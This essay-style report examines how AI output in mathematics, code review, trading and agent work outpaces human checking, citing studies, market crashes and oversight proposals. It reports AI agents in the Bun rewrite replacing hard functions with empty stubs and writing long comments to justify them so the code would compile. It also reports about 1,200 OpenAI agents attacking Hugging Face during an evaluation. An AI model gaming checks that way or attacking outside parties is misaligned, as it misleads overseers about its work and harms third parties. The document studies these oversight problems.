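Mathematicians have checked only some of the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain possibly serious errors. The boldest claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers cannot solve even approximately in reasonable time. Nobody outside the company had confirmed these claims when they appeared, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

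The release is weaker evidence than Epoch's test of how often the model succeeds, because OpenAI chose which results to publish. If each family answered one of the 4,000 questions, the model solved about 9% of them. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had urged AI companies to disclose the prompts they used, but OpenAI left them out. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems that the model failed to solve as well.

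It is also unclear who chose the questions. Some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested to Scientific American that the model itself poses problems. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the model is doing work that many in their field consider harder than proving. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate claims in his own work than to prove them.

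Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new, because a valid proof of a known theorem is still valid. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had instead found existing papers that Bloom had missed when he listed the problems as open, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. So far, establishing that a result is new has taken experts who know the literature.

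### Authors or audience

The most famous AI result of the summer was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. The conjecture concerns maps that move every point according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map can undo the original. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and subtracting y² from the first coordinate undoes it.

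A map with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place would refute the conjecture, because it could not be inverted. Finding such a map is extremely hard, but algebra software can confirm that a candidate has both properties. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and said he had discovered it using Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic.

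Smith writes more simply that an AI model disproved the conjecture. The difference matters for authorship, because Alpöge may have steered the model a lot or hardly at all. Adamczewski and Bloom raise the same problem with recent AI results in general. The users are probably skilled mathematicians, but nobody has published the prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much the users contributed.

Smith adds that Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution. Smith gives no details and does not quote Tao, so it is unclear what the AI explained or whether Tao could easily have managed without it. If the account is accurate, machines helped to find the result and then helped a leading mathematician to follow it.

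OpenAI has been more explicit about who did what. In August it released ten earlier results, each with a Lean proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the mathematical arguments, while OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. It argues that claiming human authorship of such a proof would misrepresent how it was produced.

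Human ideas may still enter a result in ways that such a statement misses. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. A Lean proof doesn't help resolve that dispute, because it shows that an argument is valid but not where the argument came from.

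Erdős problem 1 shows what a mathematician can do after the machine has finished. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers the largest never falls below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. For the powers of two, the largest is 50% of 2ⁿ, and before 2026 the best known sets had lowered this to about 22%. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any fraction, however small, some set with enough members has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

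Astra's proof does not show how large the set must be, though Bloom thinks a little more work could probably fix this. While trying to understand the proof, he recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this version more natural. This was mathematical work, even though he was the proof's audience. He and Adamczewski describe such explanations as placeholders until experts write proper papers, because the formal check makes the proofs certain but nobody has yet "digested" them.

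People also continue to write papers with AI. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that, shortly before OpenAI's release, Meta said its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians co-author six papers that solved five open problems. The mathematicians used an ordinary chat window.

### Proofs that nobody has read

One argument for publishing unread proofs is that a correct answer is useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians can build on a proved theorem, and nobody has to spend another decade trying to prove a conjecture that has been disproved. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, thought the October release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better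 at citing other people's work.

Others think this misunderstands the purpose of mathematics. Zheng and colleagues cite the mathematician William Thurston, who argued that its purpose is to advance human understanding, which a stock of formal proofs does not do by itself. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in research, reviews similar arguments by Avigad, who wants mathematicians to stay actively involved, and Henkel, who wants AI to augment mathematical reasoning rather than replace it. Mathematicians have often gained more from the techniques they invented while attacking a problem than from the answer, and although a finished proof may contain such a technique, somebody has to find it there.

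The October manuscripts do not make that easy. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. At three working days per manuscript, one person would also need almost ten years to read all 722.

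The objections apply most strongly to the results without a formal proof. A Lean proof at least settles its question, and mathematicians can study it whenever they like. Unlike the diffuse patterns that Smith calls cloud laws, it spells out every step, even if the main idea is hard to see. A manuscript that no person has read and no machine has checked provides neither an answer anyone can rely on nor an explanation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have answered much of the criticism about errors, but not the complaints about understanding.

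An AI can also use a formally proved theorem as a step in its next proof, whether or not any person has read it. If systems start to build on one another's results, mathematics could grow much faster than anyone can follow. Smith expects that people will still be needed to understand the results, if anyone cares to, and to tell AI which mathematics they want and why. The first need depends on whether people still want to understand mathematics, and the complaints about the October manuscripts suggest that mathematicians do. The second would weaken if OpenAI's model does choose some of its own problems.

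## Software: code written faster than it is reviewed

Programmers have long had partial equivalents of Lean's kernel. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its programming language, and automated tests run a program and compare the results with what the programmer expected. Neither can show that the program does what its users need. An online shop's code can compile, pass every test and still charge some customers twice for delivery if nobody wrote a test for that case. So many software teams also have a second person read each change before it takes effect.

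### From request to release

Suppose the shop wants to fix the delivery charge. Somebody describes the problem in an entry called an issue, usually on a site such as GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. A developer edits the code, runs the tests and saves related edits as a commit. The developer then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the change. Reviewers can comment, ask for revisions or approve it, and somebody merges it into the shared version of the program. From time to time the team packages the merged changes as a release that users can install.

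*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete, which became popular in 2022, suggests code as a developer types. From early 2025, agents could edit several files and run tests while a developer watched and approved the changes. Later that year, agents could work on an issue alone and submit a pull request.

| Step | What AI can do | What usually waits for a person |
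|---|---|---|
| Specify | Work from a written issue | Deciding what to build or fix |
| Write | Plan and edit code across many files | Nothing, if the agent works alone |
| Test | Run tests and revise the code | Judging whether the tests cover enough |
| Review | Comment on pull requests and approve some | Reading the change and merging it |
| Release | Very little | Deciding what to ship and when |

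### A company that asked for twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

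The order itself had little immediate effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, so the company took ten months to reach its target. Some of the increase may have had other causes. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by 46%.

Developers can meet a target like this by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones introduced by AI, and they did not measure how useful the added code was.

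The number of reviewers did not keep up.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say. But the figures also imply that about nine times as many pull requests as before got no human review.

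AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Changes that people reviewed in detail never returned to their earlier speed. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rise in volume and still took at least 73 in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, so reviewers limited the speed of only the changes they still read.

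He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because an easier review lets more code through. Reverts are better evidence, but they miss defects that nobody has noticed and code that works but is hard to maintain.

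The company was also unusually well suited to AI because it was enthusiastic about the technology, set no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, the stores that hold each project's code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. He and his colleagues therefore describe their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

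### From commits to releases

After a pull request, code still has to go through further steps before it becomes software that people use. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see how much of AI's effect remains at the end of this process. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, before so many developers used AI. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tool.

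| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. New apps became more common overall, but downloads and use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and a growing share of them had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. These data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most.

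The speed-up formula gives a rough idea of how much of the path coding takes up. If commits show how much faster coding became, the figures for commits and releases give

1.3 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/2.8)

Solving gives p ≈ 0.36, so coding made up about 36% of the path. Even if coding were instant, releases would then rise to only 1 / (1 − 0.36), or about 1.56 times the earlier level.

This calculation is only an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that the steps follow one another, that steps other than coding take as long as before, and that each release contains as much work as before. The last assumption is doubtful, because a team can put more changes into each release. The result also depends on how coding speed is measured. With lines of code instead of commits, coding's share falls to 24% and the limit to 1.32.

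Demirer and colleagues' own model implies a lower limit. In the model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with more effort, some of it human. How easily extra code can make up for scarce effort depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. If it is 0.5, their equation is identical to the speed-up formula. They estimate 0.25, which means that extra code is an even poorer substitute. Let A be the factor by which commits rise, and w the weight of the code in the final output. The equation then becomes

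releases = ((1 − w) + w/A³)^(−1/3)

With A at 2.8 and releases at 1.3 times their old level, w is about 0.57, and releases can never rise above about 1.33 times that level, however much code AI writes. If that is right, developers who use all three generations of tool already have nearly all the gain that faster coding alone can bring. Demirer and colleagues expect further gains to depend on code that needs less review, or on AI that takes over later steps.

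### Timing developers at work

Researchers could not always assume that AI makes coding faster. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The blogger Dubach reports that the trial covered 16 developers and 246 real tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

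That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed a lot. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers finished tasks in 18% less time and the new ones in 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The trial therefore probably missed much of the work on which AI saves the most time. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put other people off.

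Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. The method works well for a tool that somebody operates continuously, because the task then takes as long as the person works on it, but less well when a developer hands over a task and comes back later to a finished pull request.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a popular program for running and testing software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of websites. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must manage much of the computer's memory themselves. Memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig to rewrite. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would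 have needed about a year to do it by hand.

In May 2026 he did it in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude working at once. He supervised them alone and ran about 50 automated workflows. Each workflow repeatedly took a task from a list, wrote the code, had other copies review it and applied their corrections. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. The new version added more than a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, to read them once.

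Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing the Zig with the Rust, but did not try to read all of it. He relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks. They are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on the new version without changes. He merged the new code once it passed all of them on every type of computer Bun supports, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test to make it pass.

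Before the tests, at least two copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that had written it. In one case they noticed that code which had compiled without errors would release the same block of memory twice.

When the agents kept making the same kind of mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one stage they got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

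Within each workflow, the machine mostly chose its own next step. Its task list was about 16,000 compiler errors, and later the failing tests. Sumner decided what each workflow was for, when to start it and when the result was good enough to merge. His reading speed did not limit the pace, but the computer's disk sometimes did, because he had forgotten to pay for faster access and a single slow search could hold everything up for minutes.

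Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it. His team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a check in the Zig code also updated a list of files. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users install, so the list stopped updating there but still updated in the version developers use for testing. By July, the new version had also fixed 128 bugs found in the last Zig release.

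Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model he used, so his account is not independent. Some of it can be checked, however. The programmer Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and found signs that it was already running on the new version of Bun, which other users could get only as a preview in July 2026.

The port was also unusually well suited to AI, because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do and the tests could check much of that behaviour, much as a formal statement in Lean defines what a proof must establish. Anthropic reports that its individual developers moved ten code packages to new languages in one month, which suggests that Bun was not a one-off. A new feature, by contrast, has no older program to be compared with, and its tests may be as new as its code.

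### When review is the limit

Companies that can't review everything their developers and agents write can hire more reviewers, let AI review the code or review less of it.

Hiring more reviewers is the most obvious way to keep people in charge of quality, but it is expensive. The company that He and colleagues studied would have needed about twice the reviewers it had in April 2026 to return to its early-2025 load per reviewer, and it would have to hire more if the amount of code doubled again. AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. He and colleagues found longer waits but no extra rounds at the company they studied. Neither study tested whether hiring more reviewers reduces defects.

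AI reviewers can keep up with the volume, and the evidence from He and colleagues is fairly reassuring. At their company, AI took over much of the reviewing and reverts did not become more common. Developers who had just merged an AI-written change were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix within a week, but they were also more likely, by about the same amount, to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The comparison cannot detect defects that took longer to appear. Developers may also have given AI the safer changes.

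Atlassian, which makes software for developers, says its AI reviewer cut the time from opening a pull request to completing it by 30.8%. That figure does not show whether the reviewer catches as many bugs as a person would. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this, in benchmarks such as *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026).

Adding AI reviewers helps less when they are copies of one model, because copies tend to miss the same bugs. In the Bun port, copies of the same model wrote and reviewed the code, which may help explain why two reviewers missed subtle differences between Zig and Rust. A different model, or a person who knows both languages well, might have caught more of them.

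Many projects already review code less. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written pull requests in a large GitHub dataset got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that changes people made with AI were merged faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers who were not responsible for that part of the code than when they came from core project members. The pattern was reversed for changes made without AI.

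*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this share hardly changed from early 2024 onwards. The rate for AI-written pull requests was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, though the gap disappeared when the analysis gave weight to individual contributors. Among people who run whole fleets of agents, and so can produce the most code, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

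The most worrying figures on defects come from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. According to Hyrax (2026), Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers show that merges without any review rose by 31.3%, bugs per developer by 54% and incidents per pull request by 243%. Developers also completed 34% more tasks, so bugs per task rose by only about 15% if both figures cover the same work. The rise in incidents is harder to explain by higher output, because it is measured per pull request. But the data compare two periods rather than reviewed and unreviewed code, so they cannot show that missing reviews caused the defects.

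These results may be compatible with the flat revert rate He and colleagues found. A revert requires somebody to notice the problem and decide to undo the change, whereas an incident can happen months later in code that nobody remembers. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found that agent-written code on GitHub later went through more changes than human-written code. Agents may leave more to repair, or developers may be quicker to rewrite code they didn't write themselves.

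He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. A change that existing tests can check thoroughly, like much of the Bun port, seems a better candidate for skipping review than one whose purpose is clear only to the person who asked for it.

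## Trading and software agents: events faster than human supervision

Code that nobody has reviewed can at least wait in a queue. An order to buy shares takes effect as soon as another trader's computer matches it, and a software agent's command takes effect as soon as the agent issues it. Anyone supervising such a system has to catch a mistake while it is happening. If a faulty system does damage at a steady rate r, the total before it stops is

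damage = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

A faster machine raises r, but the three times in the bracket stay about the same as long as a person has to notice, decide and act.

### What a person can follow

Most people need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer if they first have to choose between buttons. Adults read roughly 250 words a minute, so a supervisor can read about 20 words in five seconds. Working out what they mean for a system that has gone wrong takes much longer.

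*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates the limit on human behaviour at about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses take in about a billion. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For example, a typist who manages 120 words a minute makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. The paper's figures for people solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded and playing fast video games are of the same order.

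Critics object that such tasks count deliberate choices and leave out most of what a brain does, such as constantly adjusting dozens of muscles to walk over rough ground. The figure also depends on how many alternatives the researcher thinks a person is choosing between. The first objection matters less for supervision, because diagnosing an unfamiliar fault is deliberate work. But bits are a poor measure of a supervisor's value, because pressing a stop button conveys a single bit, and the hard part is finding out in time whether to press it.

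### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4% when the main indices fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. This account comes from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

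The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to the official report, the same company had earlier sold as many contracts by combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

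The table lists the afternoon's events in Eastern time. It draws on the official report, which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length; the Senate testimony of Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that runs the exchange; and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
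| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange's software pauses trading in the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, with the index future at 1056.75 |
| About 2:48 | The price reaches 1097 |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the fall |

A rule that ties selling to volume can speed up its own selling, because each sale adds to the volume. If 100,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program's sales target for the next was about 9,000, and if volume doubled, the target rose to 18,000. Volume rose, partly because fast-trading firms were passing contracts among themselves. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000.

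The crash did not require any of these machines to break down. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, with an account number for each buyer and seller. They found that the high-frequency traders, the firms whose computers trade fastest and most often, behaved the same way during the crash as before it. These firms and the slower market makers usually buy when others want to sell, then resell soon afterwards. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000 in a few minutes.

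The cause is still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues mention an analysis by the data firm Nanex, which argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately at the available price. Other researchers found that about half of its orders were of that kind.

The pause came from a safeguard that the exchange had set up in advance for cases where a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price beyond a fixed range, which for the E-mini was six index points. For five seconds traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then held an auction like the one that opens each trading day, and continuous trading resumed from the auction price. Duffy told senators that the price rose more than 40 points, or almost 4%, in the next three minutes.

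The pause lasted five seconds, long enough for computers to send new buy orders but too short for almost anyone to work out what was happening. The fund's program kept selling for more than five minutes after trading resumed, but prices began to recover before it stopped, so the pause probably helped. However, prices may have already fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the pause.

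It also protected only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, and many of those trades came from ordinary investors' orders. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators' finding that the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large enough fall, did not trigger. Many trading firms also had their own automatic pauses. A pause can protect the firm that uses it, but when many firms withdraw at once, buyers can vanish, which makes things worse for everyone else.

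Understanding the crash took far longer than the crash itself. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and their main findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

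Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test Power Peg again.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When trading opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter.

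Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. The loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute.

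From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Anyone who read one of the first would have had well over an hour to investigate before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, senior staff also saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, which the faulty orders would have passed in less than a second at that morning's average rate. But the limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. Knight's main risk screen sounded no alarm, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell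 where the position came from.

Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency and left the problem mainly to its technology team. The team tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Speed is only part of the explanation, since a second technician could have found the missing code days earlier. After the market opened, though, every minute spent on diagnosis was expensive, and Knight should have disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterwards. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to do this. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, triggered when their losses or profits passed a limit, but it had nothing similar for the router.

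### The person who takes over

Knight's technicians had to deal with a function that the firm had not used for nine years, in a situation they had presumably never faced. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this kind of problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and that people are poorly suited to both jobs. She cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators who only watch also gradually lose the skill of running the plant by hand, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time the automation fails. The situation they then face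 is likely to be unusually difficult, because the automation handles the easy ones.

Operators lose manual skill, and they can also forget how a process works, partly because they no longer use the knowledge often. When they take over suddenly, they have not been following the state of the plant, and they may have to act on very little information before they have had time to think. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running the old ones, and that their successors would not have this experience.

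When a computer decides faster than its operator and weighs more factors, the operator can't check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which is hard if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Chess players have the same difficulty deciding whether their engine is wrong.

She recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is unsafe. She also said automatic systems should fail obviously, because a machine that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it's beyond control. A reliable system may need more investment in training than an unreliable one, because its operators get so little practice on the job.

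Bainbridge's argument was mostly about skills that people lose over months or years, so neither market case tests it directly. It may apply to programmers sooner than to traders. A developer who has written code for ten years can use that experience to supervise an agent, but someone who has only supervised agents would have to get the necessary knowledge another way.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

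AI agents make the problem more general, because they can do many kinds of work and choose many of their own steps. One of the few large studies of how people supervise them is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which mainly covers Claude Code. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

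The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. From mid-January these turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may also have gone back from hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

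By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in.

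That reading is plausible, but if experienced users set harder tasks with more steps, they may interrupt more often and still see a smaller share of what the agent does. Interruptions per turn are a poor measure of how much of the work anyone looked at. The Decoder reported the same figures under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which does suggest that many of these users were following the work closely. Another 17% stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

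The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. No trading program of 2010 or 2012 could ask a person whether an order looked right. But Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments, and it may not ask at all when it is confident but mistaken.

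Turn length also doesn't capture work that agents do in parallel. Anthropic notes that splitting a task among several agents makes each turn shorter. The rewrite of Bun used up to 64 copies of Claude under one supervisor. By the spring, supervising agents had become a substantial part of users' working lives. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

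In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during an evaluation in which many of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July. Assuming 50 words per message or file and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, one person would need about 230 hours to read everything. Ten people reading eight hours a day could finish in three days, which is soon enough for an investigation afterwards but much too late to stop anything on the day.

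### Supervising without approving everything

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay in charge of AI without reviewing everything it does. They consider requiring approval for every action an extreme form of oversight that rarely works, because either the person approves actions without scrutiny or a competitor with a faster, less safe system wins.

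Suppose that an agent takes 5 seconds per step and a person takes 20 seconds to read and approve it. The person then accounts for 80% of the time, and removing them makes the work five times faster. Cutting the check to a two-second glance, enough to read about eight words, makes the work about 3.6 times faster while formally keeping the approval. A user in a hurry has good reason to glance, and the record will look the same as if they had read the whole step.

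Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a mixture of other methods. Companies can audit a system before deployment and periodically afterwards, and monitor it so that people can step in when it behaves unexpectedly. They can limit its access to what its task needs and make its actions reversible. Fail-safes put a broken system into a safe state, and circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect narrow automatic tools to do the fastest work, with these methods as a supplement.

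The 2010 crash provides some of the best support for this approach. No person could have approved each E-mini order, and none needed to, because the designers of the pause had calmly decided in advance how large a fall should trigger it and how long it should last. The machine then applied their decision faster than any human could. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the circuit breakers introduced after the crash as an example of regulators responding sensibly to a new danger.

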